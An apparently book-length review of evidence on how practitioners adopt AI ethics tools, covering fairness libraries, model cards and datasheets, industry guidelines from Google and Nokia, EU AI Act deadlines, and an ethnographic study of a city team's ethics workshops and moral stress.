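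Many fairness libraries are no longer maintained. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60 fairness tools and classed only 32 per cent as active. More than half had become inactive within three years. The best-known tools did better. Developers had made 838 copies of AI Fairness 360 under their own accounts and 418 of Fairlearn, and Fairlearn had received steady contributions every year. Practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study said they chose libraries partly for regular maintenance and compatibility with their existing code, so an abandoned library is unlikely to gain many users.

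Such counts can overstate or understate use. A student may copy a library for a course and never open it. Download figures have the same problem, because automated systems often download a library again each time they test a program, while a large company may download it once and share it with hundreds of staff. More importantly, banks and hospitals rarely publish their code, so public projects leave out many of the models that matter most. A company can also measure fairness without a library, since the audit above needs only division.

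Low use in open source is still evidence about voluntary adoption. The libraries are free and fit into existing code, and volunteers on a public project seldom have a manager who requires a fairness audit. If workflow fit were enough, we might expect more than a few dozen serious projects to use them. Cannavale and colleagues also cite research by Voria and others, who applied technology acceptance theory to fairness toolkits in industry and found that managers played a key role in adoption. This supports the rival explanation that people use ethics tools when their circumstances call for it.

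### Chatbots and other generative models

The libraries' designers intended them for models that sort people into categories or give them scores, but the libraries also suit a language model that does this work. If an employer uses a chatbot to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject", a data scientist can audit the answers just as in the loan example.

Most uses of generative models are harder to fit into that table. When a chatbot writes a reference letter, there is no correct answer to compare it with, and the person it may harm is the subject of the letter, not the user. A team could generate 1,000 letters for men and 1,000 for women from prompts that differ only in the name, have people rate how strongly each letter praises the candidate's ability, and compare the averages. A fairness library can do the final comparison, which is the easy part, but the result depends mostly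 on which letters the team asks for and how it defines praise.

The methods for reducing a gap transfer even less well. A company that rents a language model from another company can't reweigh the original training data or retrain the model under a constraint. Das and colleagues note that adjusting the outputs is useful in this situation, but the usual techniques work on scores or yes-or-no answers, not on text such as a letter.

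Developers' interest has been moving towards tools made for language models. Mim and colleagues found that activity around John Snow Labs' LangTest and Microsoft's SafeNLP surged in 2023 and 2024. Giskard had also grown quickly and had the most GitHub stars of any tool in their sample, while interest in Google's older What-If Tool had declined. A star works like a bookmark, so it shows that a developer noticed a tool but is little evidence that they tested a chatbot with it.

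## Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. A datasheet does much the same for a dataset. Researchers proposed both in 2018, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each. Those citations mostly show that other researchers have noticed the templates. Developers often publish documentation with their models and datasets, so researchers can also count how many used a template and see which parts they left blank.

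### What the templates ask for

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. They wanted people who create a dataset to think about its risks while they can still change it, and people who choose one to know whether it suits their purpose. The questions in a datasheet follow the life of a dataset, from the reason for creating it to its maintenance. They include whether the people in the data consented and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

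In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages that would let people compare models on ethical grounds as well as accuracy, and discourage them from using a model for purposes it doesn't suit. They also hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. They mainly asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women had no chance of a job.

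One of their two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. In shortened form, part of it reads:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, describing pictures to blind people, finding photos of people smiling |
| Unsuitable use | Detecting emotions, because the labels record only what faces look like |
| Factors tested | Gender and age group, as other people judged them from the photos |
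| Caveats | No results by race or skin type, although these are a known source of errors |

The card also gives error rates for each group. The model often missed men's smiles, but with older men it was especially likely to detect a smile that wasn't there. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the person who writes it, and they also recommend independent audits.

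Datasheets had more input from their intended users than model cards did. Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year using comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners, civil servants and lawyers. They also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies to see where the questions failed. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the rest of the datasheet. Mitchell and colleagues kept a separate section for ethical considerations in model cards and left studies of how people use the cards to future work.

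### What developers write in model cards

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) describes the model card as the site's default document. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined all 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022. The 32,111 models with a card (about 43 per cent) accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which of the usual sections they contained.

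| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7 per cent of models on the site had a card with a section on limitations. The share of cards with such a section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after adjusting for the type of model. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, the practice Mitchell and colleagues wanted to change.

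Even the 43 per cent is a generous measure of adoption. Most software projects come with a "README", a text file that introduces the project, and Hugging Face labels this file "Model Card" whatever it contains. Two sentences about installation would therefore count as a model card.

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) assessed 132 documents using 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original model card template: 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 cards on GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 ordinary GitHub READMEs that did not mention model cards. Only 32 per cent of the documents mentioned uses to avoid, and 35 per cent discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10 per cent described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, or gave measurements of one.

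The Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias, and Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 for the models' creators. The company cards and the GitHub cards were fuller but often shallow. In its entire ethics section, one company said only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, a doubtful remedy that users of fairness libraries also chose.

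Dataset documentation is similarly uneven. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent of the cards had every suggested section, compared with 7.9 per cent for datasets nobody had downloaded. The section on the data's social impact and limitations had the least text.

There appears to be no directly comparable count of model cards from 2025 or 2026. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, roughly 60 per cent covered uses to avoid, and about 20 per cent covered interpretability (how far people can understand the model's workings). These figures are much higher than the earlier ones, but the sample is small and the categories differ, so they are weak evidence of improvement. *Anatomy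 of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found that when developers adapted an existing model, the new card tended to be shorter and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

### Cards and downloads

Popular models have fuller cards, but this doesn't show that cards make models popular. A team with a popular model may have more staff to write the card and more users asking questions. Liang and colleagues therefore added cards to test their effect. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long.

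The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the intervention, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. They then subtracted the second group's change in downloads from the first group's, to remove the effect of anything that influenced all the models equally.

The researchers added the cards in two batches, with different results. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent in the control group, so the estimated effect was slightly below zero. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), with no significant change in the control group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, so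 the holiday doesn't explain the difference.

A reliable increase in downloads would matter for adoption because it would give developers a selfish reason to write model cards. A card that attracts users is useful to its author, by Davis's definition, in a way that most ethics tools are not. But an increase in downloads would not show that the card served its ethical purpose. If a card warns people not to use a model for medical diagnosis and they listen, downloads might fall.

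### Writing a datasheet and reading one

Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, studied the people who would have to write datasheets. They interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company in the summer of 2020, had them fill in a 15-page form containing all 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again.

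Participants thought documentation was useful, mainly for finding datasets and helping new colleagues. One team had already created its own datasheet to record where data came from. The team had once built a model on data that proved "useless just because there was no documentation on it", according to a team member. It adopted the datasheet voluntarily, for its own convenience.

Participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though some of the questions covered consent and sensitive groups. They cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset for use than about whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. Gebru and colleagues had spread the ethical questions throughout the datasheet so that teams would answer them, which may have made the purpose of those questions harder to recognise. But the study wasn't a fair test of datasheets. Heger and colleagues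 left out the guidance on when to answer each question, and ten of the 14 participants chose data that arrived continuously, whereas datasheets suit data that seldom changes.

Reading a good datasheet seems more promising. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning engineers a fictional request from a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior" on camera. The engineers also received 171 photographs of faces, mostly of white men, and had about 25 minutes to think aloud as they planned how to use them. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet for the photographs.

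Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. One asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" With groups this small, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

By the end of the interviews, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had mentioned an ethical problem, as had 10 of the 11 with one. The remaining engineer never read the datasheet. The engineers evidently knew about such problems already, and the datasheet may have brought them to mind earlier, when it is easier to change a plan. However, Boyd wrote the datasheet herself, and few developers are as candid as she was in stating that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have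 consented. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing.

### Prompts inside the programming environment

Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers treat model cards as an afterthought, so they built DocML, a tool that makes writing the card part of developers' ordinary work. It runs inside a computational notebook, a document where data scientists write code and see its results. A panel beside the code lists the sections of a model card, with a short explanation of each and links to good examples. DocML also links sections of the card to the relevant code and warns users about empty sections when they export the card.

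The researchers tested DocML with 16 notebook users, randomly assigning half to work without it. Everyone had learned about model cards beforehand. In two tasks of about 20 minutes each, participants chose or built a model and improved a poor model card. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race, and none of the other eight did. But because of a technical fault, one of the three could not use DocML until the end of the second task. Even counting that person, the difference could easily be due to chance.

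DocML didn't make the cards more accurate either. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code. The eight people with DocML fixed nine of a possible 24, and the eight without it fixed ten. The unassisted group also started from a card with only a few sections, so the experiment can't show whether the prompts helped more than a plain list of headings would have.

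### Template, platform or demand

Developers might write model cards because the template is easy, because a platform displays the card and prompts for it, or because readers and regulators ask for it. The evidence is clearest that an easy template isn't enough by itself. Anyone on GitHub could use the template, and Google had released a free toolkit in 2020 that filled in part of the card automatically. Yet when Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub, they found only 24 projects with recognisable model cards, only one of which used the toolkit.

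The figure of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face includes every README, while the GitHub figure includes only projects that had deliberately adopted model cards, so comparing the two doesn't show that the platform increased adoption. Hugging Face certainly spread the name "model card", but it is much less clear that it changed what developers wrote, since its cards contained no more of the recommended information than ordinary READMEs.

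The evidence for automatic defaults is better. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. Without these, only 97 of the 32,111 cards, or 0.3 per cent, would have had the section. Having software fill in a section evidently works far better than giving developers a heading to fill in themselves. But the developers who used these tools may never have decided to report their carbon emissions, or even noticed that they had.

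The effect of readers' demands is hard to separate from the other effects of popularity. The most downloaded models had more complete cards in Liang and colleagues' count, but Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the top 100 models and the next 270. Company cards were among the most complete, perhaps because customers or managers had asked for them, but companies also have more staff to write them. Liang and colleagues' count dates from 2022, before the European Union's main documentation duties for AI applied, so it can't show the effect of regulation.

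Hugging Face could randomly show different prompts to people who upload models and compare what each group writes. One group might see the current template, another might have to answer a question about unsuitable uses before publishing, and a third might be told how many people had looked for that information.

### Cards written by language models

Practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study wanted software to do as much of the documentation as possible. Gebru and colleagues had already rejected automating datasheets in this way because it would remove the occasion to think carefully. Heger and colleagues likewise decided not to turn the request directly into a design requirement.

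Language models have since made it much easier to generate a whole card. Liang and colleagues' list of resources for card writers includes ChatGPT, as a way to brainstorm limitations. For *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues built a system that retrieves information about a model and has a language model write the card. They report that its cards were more complete than those written by people. The method depends on what information is available to retrieve. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) notes that model pages on Hugging Face contain the model and its settings but lack the source code that older documentation tools draw on.

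Whether automation does harm depends on the section. Few people learn anything by typing in a version number or copying a table of results, and software will probably make fewer mistakes. A coding agent could also run the tests for different groups that most developers leave out, which would be better than a blank evaluation section. But if the bank from the earlier examples asked a language model to write the limitations section for its loan model, the language model might write that the loan model "may reflect historical biases in its training data", which is true of almost any loan model. That sentence would fill the section even if no one at the bank had checked how the loan model treats women.

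Documentation generated by a language model can therefore meet one of the two original aims without meeting the other. Someone choosing a dataset needs accurate information and cares little who wrote it. The engineers in Boyd's experiment had no part in writing the datasheet that seemed to help them. But if a model answers the datasheet's questions, the dataset's creator loses the chance to notice a problem while answering them. The model could instead interview the creator, ask for evidence when an answer is vague, and write up the replies. This would take longer than generating the card in one step, so developers would probably need a reason to choose it.

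Automatically written model cards also make it less useful to count how many cards have a given section. In 2022, a limitations section usually meant that somebody had spent at least a few minutes thinking about limitations. If language models write most cards, nearly every card could have that section even if developers think about limitations less than before.

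## Guidebooks for product teams: Google's People + AI Guidebook and Nokia's guideline tool

Before a data scientist opens a fairness library, designers and product managers have settled many questions, such as what an AI product is for and how much control its users have. Technology companies have published more than a dozen sets of guidelines for these decisions. Google's People + AI Guidebook is one of the few that researchers have studied by interviewing people who used it in their jobs. The published evidence on Nokia's guideline tool comes from its development and one short test. However, Nokia's researchers matched the guidelines to a coming law, which could lead people to use the tool even if they don't like it.

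### How product teams use Google's guidebook

The Guidebook has six chapters, on user needs, data, users' expectations, explanations and trust, feedback and control, and errors. It also includes design examples, case studies and a workshop kit. It is only partly an ethics tool, because most of its advice is about making products that users can understand and trust. That advice overlaps with ethics in matters such as explaining a decision.

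It is unclear how far practitioners helped to design Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which describes its recommendations as based on data and insights from more than a hundred people. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) looked at guidelines from Google, Apple and Microsoft, and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its own. The Guidebook's use is therefore weak evidence for or against the participation prediction.

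For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people from 23 product teams at 14 organisations. Sixteen worked at Google. The interviewees were mainly designers, user researchers and product managers, because the researchers could not recruit any engineers or data scientists. Everyone had already used the Guidebook, so the study can't show how many people look at it once and never return. Google funded the research, and two of the researchers had worked on the Guidebook, though neither conducted the interviews.

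Participants had often used the Guidebook to teach or persuade their colleagues, though the researchers had expected to hear mainly about product design. Seven people with no AI experience had used it to educate themselves. One participant gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few used its chapters as the outline for an internal course.

Seven participants cited the Guidebook to win support for their recommendations. A product manager said that without such principles, personal preference could decide a discussion about a feature. When data scientists asked a user researcher whether her team's interview findings applied more widely, the team could also point to the Guidebook. ACM hopes professionals will use its Code of Ethics in a similar way, as an outside authority in an argument at work.

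Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, using Google's as a reference. A designer who worked on medical diagnosis said that her team would have to adapt any such resource "regardless of how good" it was. Another wanted examples from medical imaging because general medical ones were not close enough. Teams also have to adapt Microsoft's fairness checklist, but the eleven teams here had chosen to do the work, which suggests that people will tolerate a poor fit with their workflow if they expect to benefit. Several participants found it hard to make colleagues aware of the in-house guidelines.

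The Guidebook is useful by Davis's definition because it helps designers learn a new field and win arguments at work. Designers' choice to use it is therefore weak evidence that engineers would choose an equally well-written guide to fairness.

### What the Guidebook did not help with

Some participants used the Guidebook's worksheets to check that a product would solve a real problem. One product manager described data scientists who were trying to predict when a search would finish loading its last result. By talking to users, the team learned that they cared only about the first three results.

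Participants wanted help earlier, when a team decides what to build. One said the Guidebook focused on "optimizing a design you already have". A few had made their own lists of what AI can do, such as recommend or predict, so that designers could brainstorm with a realistic idea of the technology.

They mostly wanted to find good uses for AI, which is different from asking whether a product should exist. A list of AI's capabilities might help a team think of new products without helping it reject any. Lack of authority was also a problem, and a better guidebook would not fix it. One designer's projects usually came with machine learning already chosen, so she rarely got to ask whether to use it at all.

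Participants used the chapter on data least, although it covers bias in how teams collect and evaluate data. Most of them worked with models that someone else had trained. Of the 20 participants who were not managers, only three had helped collect the original training data. Yildirim and colleagues also found that practitioners lacked the vocabulary to describe fairness problems.

Participants often thought the Guidebook had improved their products, but several struggled to measure its impact. The measures they mentioned included feature adoption, user satisfaction and the time taken to finish a task. These cover only users, not other people the product affects. For example, one participant worked on software that screens job applications. Recruiters could be very satisfied with such software even if it wrongly rejected good applicants.

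### How Nokia's researchers derived 22 guidelines

In *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) wanted guidelines that reflected current regulation and that both technical and non-technical staff could use. They began with 17 research papers, selected without a systematic search, and extracted 16 recommended actions. Teams decide how to carry out each action. For example, one action is to report results separately for groups such as men and women, but the team chooses the fairness measure.

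The researchers revised the list 11 times. AI researchers and developers helped them find vague wording and asked for examples. The paper gives the number of interviewees as five in one place and ten in another. Standardisation experts then compared the list with eight AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They added six guidelines, including one on getting approval from an ethics committee and one on safely shutting down old systems, which brought the total to 22.

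Finally, two of the researchers matched each guideline to the most relevant articles of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They used the 2021 draft because the final law did not yet exist.

The paper describes the guidelines as "grounded in regulations", but the connection is fairly loose. Three of them, on environmental impact, diverse teams and ethics training, match only draft Article 69, which covered voluntary codes of conduct. The draft had 85 articles and the final Act has 113, so a company would have to redo the matching. A match means only that a guideline and an article concern the same subject, so a team could follow the guideline without meeting the legal requirement.

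The researchers next interviewed ten practitioners at a large technology company for about half an hour each, showing them the list and asking how to turn it into an interactive tool. The practitioners found the number of guidelines daunting. They wanted smaller pieces, clear navigation, a way to save and share answers, and feedback at the end. One suggested a score for how responsible a system was, and another warned that feedback "should not make me anxious".

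The resulting website shows the guidelines one at a time as cards, selected according to the user's role and the stage of the project. The user marks whether the team has followed each guideline and, if not, whether it should do so later. The website sorts the cards into three piles (done, to consider and not applicable) and produces a report. The format is simpler, but an engineer must still go through 20 cards for the development stage alone. The ten practitioners had much more influence on how the tool presents the guidelines than on what the guidelines require.

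### What "usable" meant

In October and November 2022, 14 other people from the same company tried the tool: five researchers, three engineers, three designers and three managers. They spent up to 20 minutes with the tool and up to 20 with Microsoft's fairness checklist, thinking about their current projects, and rated both on the System Usability Scale. The tool scored 66 out of 100 on average and the checklist 44.

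The paper bases its claim that the guidelines are usable on this score of 66 and on interviews with the 14 participants. Ten of them found the guidelines comprehensive and suited to their roles, and 12 thought they were good for raising awareness. But the score is slightly below the average of about 70 for published scores. With only 14 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 75, so the tool could be a little better than the average product or a good deal worse.

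The 22-point lead over the checklist is probably not due to chance, but the comparison was uneven because the guidelines had an interactive design based on advice from the company's own staff, while the checklist was a plain web page. Microsoft's items might have scored just as well if they had been presented on cards. Three designers and three managers are also too few to show that the tool works for every role, and 13 of the 14 participants had doctorates.

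Constantinides and colleagues did not measure later adoption. They acknowledge that their study gives no direct evidence of effectiveness, which would require long-term research comparing projects with and without the guidelines. Their method would also have missed much of what Yildirim and colleagues found, because 20 minutes is too short to build a course around a tool or rewrite it for a hospital.

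They also warn that practitioners may avoid the guidelines if they fear being held responsible. The tool's report could add to this fear because it lists precautions that a team considered but did not take. The list helps a manager plan the next version, but after an accident a lawyer could use it to argue that the team was responsible.

### Two more co-designed tools

In another Nokia project, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues developed a form for describing what an AI system is for, who it might harm, and what the company will do about it (*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, 2024). Fourteen practitioners and six compliance experts commented on successive versions in individual half-hour sessions.

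These sessions changed the content. Laws and standards often distinguish between harm to individuals, groups and society, but practitioners struggled to imagine realistic risks under those headings. The researchers therefore grouped the risks by their source: the technology, people's interaction with it, and its wider effects. Compliance experts pointed out that existing templates often missed people who neither use a system nor are its direct subjects. Practitioners agreed that this mattered but had trouble saying how such people might be affected.

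Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared a completed report about an app for meetings with a more conventional one on the same app. They found the new report more complete and broader in scope, but rated both as very easy to complete and navigate. None of them filled in either form for the study. Two people who had worked on the app answered the questions in advance, and the researchers put the answers into the template, so the ratings don't measure how hard the form is to fill in.

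The evaluation may not have been independent either. Bogucka and colleagues describe the evaluators as new participants, but the ages, fields and experience of the eight practitioners almost exactly match those of the first eight co-designers. If they were the same people, they were partly judging their own work.

There is even less evidence for the general AI ethics tool that Hladikova and colleagues tried out in the self-driving car industry. The tool is a website with advice for each stage of development, based partly on a catalogue of 106 existing methods and tools, and companies in any field can copy and adapt it. The researchers added a section for self-driving cars and, in January 2024, emailed a survey to 40 autonomous driving companies. They received nine responses, seven of them complete. Respondents found the tool relatable but still too abstract, which was the problem the researchers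 had set out to fix, and asked for more detail, precise instructions and examples. The survey did not measure adoption, and people who ignored the email may well have liked the tool less than those who replied.

### What changes when the law requires a form

A bank that must complete an assessment before using a loan model will do so even if the form would score 44 on the System Usability Scale. A confusing form still wastes time and leads to mistakes, but when an assessment is mandatory, ease of use has little influence on whether people complete it.

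In the Nokia evaluation, participants found Microsoft's checklist harder to use but considered it relevant to audits and certification and described it as a "safeguard". This is slight evidence that a company expecting an inspection might choose the checklist even if its staff preferred another tool.

The AI Act is the most important example of a mandate, but its strictest duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and simplified documentation for smaller companies. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, which describes the banned and high-risk uses.

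| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August |
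| 2 December 2027 (postponed) | Rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit |
| 2 August 2028 (postponed) | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots |

As of December 2026, a company may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions, but the Act's high-risk rules for hiring software do not yet apply. Other laws, including those against discrimination, still apply to that software.

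The postponement also covers the Act's closest equivalent to an ethics tool, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance will have to identify who a high-risk system affects, how it could harm them, and how people will oversee it. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so if a bank buys its loan model from a software company, the engineers who designed it may never see the assessment.

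The delay was partly because technical standards were late. A company that follows the EU's "harmonised" standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. Nokia's researchers used other ISO standards, which do not provide this legal benefit.

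Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and delayed the excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. If she is right, companies will face much the same paperwork in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026, but they will have had 16 more months to make it part of their normal work.

### Reflection or paperwork

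Little direct evidence shows whether a legal duty makes AI teams think harder about what they build. A law does not guarantee that people will even produce the paperwork. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from 18 of them. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

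Hospitals provide better evidence about what happens when nearly everyone complies. In 2010 Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported very high use. David Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each introduced its checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed.

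In an earlier pilot study at eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after staff started using a similar checklist. Perhaps many surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt. But the death rate in Ontario was already lower, which left less room for improvement, and three months may be too short for a team to change its habits.

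Bogucka and colleagues note that staff filling in an AI impact assessment might be afraid to report negative impacts, which would make problems look smaller than they are. A legal duty to complete the assessment could make this worse, because an honest answer might delay a launch or give the regulator a reason to investigate. It could also help an engineer who wants to raise a concern, because the company would have to answer the form's questions about negative impacts.

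Making assessments compulsory can also increase both reflection and paperwork. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies complete a voluntary assessment, and it leads 15 of them to improve a product. A law then makes the other 80 complete it too, but only eight of those improve anything. The share of assessments that lead to an improvement falls from 75 to 23 per cent, so the typical assessment looks much more like a formality. Yet the number of companies that improve a product rises from 15 to 23. Whether the law is worthwhile depends on how serious the problems were and how much time the other 77 companies spent on their forms.

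The postponement gives researchers a chance to test this properly. They could record how often banks and insurers change, delay or abandon an AI system after assessing it, both now and after December 2027. Comparing them with similar companies that the duty doesn't cover would show how much had changed for other reasons. Researchers would also need to look at early versions of each system, because a team that expects a strict assessment may fix problems before anyone fills in the form.

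## A European city's data manifesto and ethics workshops

Researchers have rarely watched a team use an ethics tool in its ordinary work. Of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only three reported using contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people while they do their jobs. One of the most detailed accounts, *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025), comes from outside industry. It follows a team of AI developers in the government of a large, unnamed European city. The researchers call this a best-case scenario because the city had spent years on its ethics toolkit and the team wanted to use it. The team kept using it, but its members suspected throughout that they were doing something wrong.

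### The manifesto and the toolkit

The city began with a manifesto on the responsible use of data, which citizens, businesses and public bodies wrote together. Its principles include that data use should benefit everybody and that everyone should be able to understand the city's models. Affected people therefore had a say in the principles, whereas only practitioners attended the workshops on Microsoft's fairness checklist. But like most ethics codes, the manifesto leaves developers to work out what its principles mean for a particular project.

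The city accepted that its staff would need time and skills to apply the principles. Ethicists and designers on its staff worked together to create a toolkit tailored to how the technical teams worked. The published accounts do not describe the developers as co-designers, so the case is better evidence about fitting a tool to a workflow than about involving its users in the design. By autumn 2023 the manifesto was about five years old, and teams had been using the workshop materials for about a year.

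Adoption was slow but apparently voluntary. In her doctoral thesis on the same fieldwork, *You are doing it wrong*, Rattay (2024) describes workshops that teams organised themselves and nobody else assessed. The city's public commitment to the manifesto probably made it easier for teams to spend working hours on it.

### The four steps of a workshop

A team's first workshop is a training session with one of the city's ethicists or another expert facilitator. It starts with an introduction to ethical questions about data, because some participants have never thought about them. The team then works on one of its own projects, using a poster the size of a tablecloth.

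1. The team specifies what the project is about and whom it is for. The toolkit calls this finding the "North Star", and even people who have worked together for a long time are often surprised by the result.
2. The team answers questions that connect the manifesto's values to the project.
3. The team rates itself on each value and lists the risks that come with its lower scores.
4. The team thinks of ways to reduce those risks, decides which matter most, and writes a short project brief. The brief is at the edge of the poster, so the team can cut it off and hang it up by their desks.

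For example, a team building a route planner might give itself a low score for benefiting everybody because the first version will help wheelchair users but not blind people. It might then decide to state this limitation clearly at launch and to interview blind residents before starting the second version.

After the training, the team is supposed to run a shorter workshop on its own for each new project. It also chooses one member as its "ethics owner" to organise these workshops or find someone else to do so. (The researchers use this title instead of the city's to protect the participants' anonymity.) As with Microsoft's checklist, each team judges for itself whether it has done enough.

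### How the researchers studied the team

Sonja Rattay, who had worked as a designer, joined two teams in the city's innovation department in autumn 2023. She spent five weeks with them in person and attended meetings online for about three months around that time. She conducted 13 formal interviews and sat in on 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions. She also worked on one of the projects, a route planner for people with mobility impairments.

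Working alongside the teams let Rattay notice things people might not mention in an interview. In one online meeting, the project manager asked everyone to switch on their cameras and a lead developer refused. From what she had seen of the people involved, Rattay concluded that the argument was really about roles and authority. She kept a diary and sent regular reports to her co-authors, and participants later commented on drafts of the paper.

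The published analysis focuses on the team that kept working with the toolkit. Its five core members, given pseudonyms by the researchers, were Sarah, the team lead; Paul, an AI specialist; Nadine, a data scientist and the ethics owner; Eli, a junior data analyst; and Johan, the project manager. When Rattay arrived, they had known the manifesto for about six months, attended the training and run one workshop on their own. She observed three more workshops.

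### Moral stress

Rattay and colleagues noticed that the team often expressed anxiety and frustration about its ethics work. While analysing their notes, they recognised this as moral stress, a concept from management research. Reynolds, Owens and Rubenstein (2012), in *Moral Stress*, define it as a psychological state that comes from being unsure whether one can fulfil one's moral obligations. They propose that it arises when several people make competing claims on limited resources, or when a person's roles conflict. In their model, the effect also depends on how much the person attends to the moral side of those claims.

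An ethics workshop is meant to increase that attention. Rattay and colleagues cite research that links greater moral awareness to more stress when people's roles and surroundings conflict with it. If a toolkit makes a team notice more problems but gives it no more power to solve them, we should expect the team to become more uneasy.

Nursing research has a related concept called "moral distress". In *Moral distress*, Brown and Solbakk (2026) trace it to Andrew Jameton, who in 1984 described the distress of knowing the right thing to do when institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. For example, a nurse may believe that aggressive treatment is making a dying patient suffer needlessly but have no authority to resist the doctor's order. Other researchers have since broadened the term to cover dilemmas and uncertainty. In their literature review, *What is 'moral distress'?*, Morley,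 Ives and colleagues (2017) complain that the many redefinitions have left much of the research conceptually unclear.

Rattay and colleagues treat moral stress and moral distress as two names for the same thing. But the city's team sometimes didn't know what was right and sometimes knew but couldn't do it, and people in these two situations may need different help.

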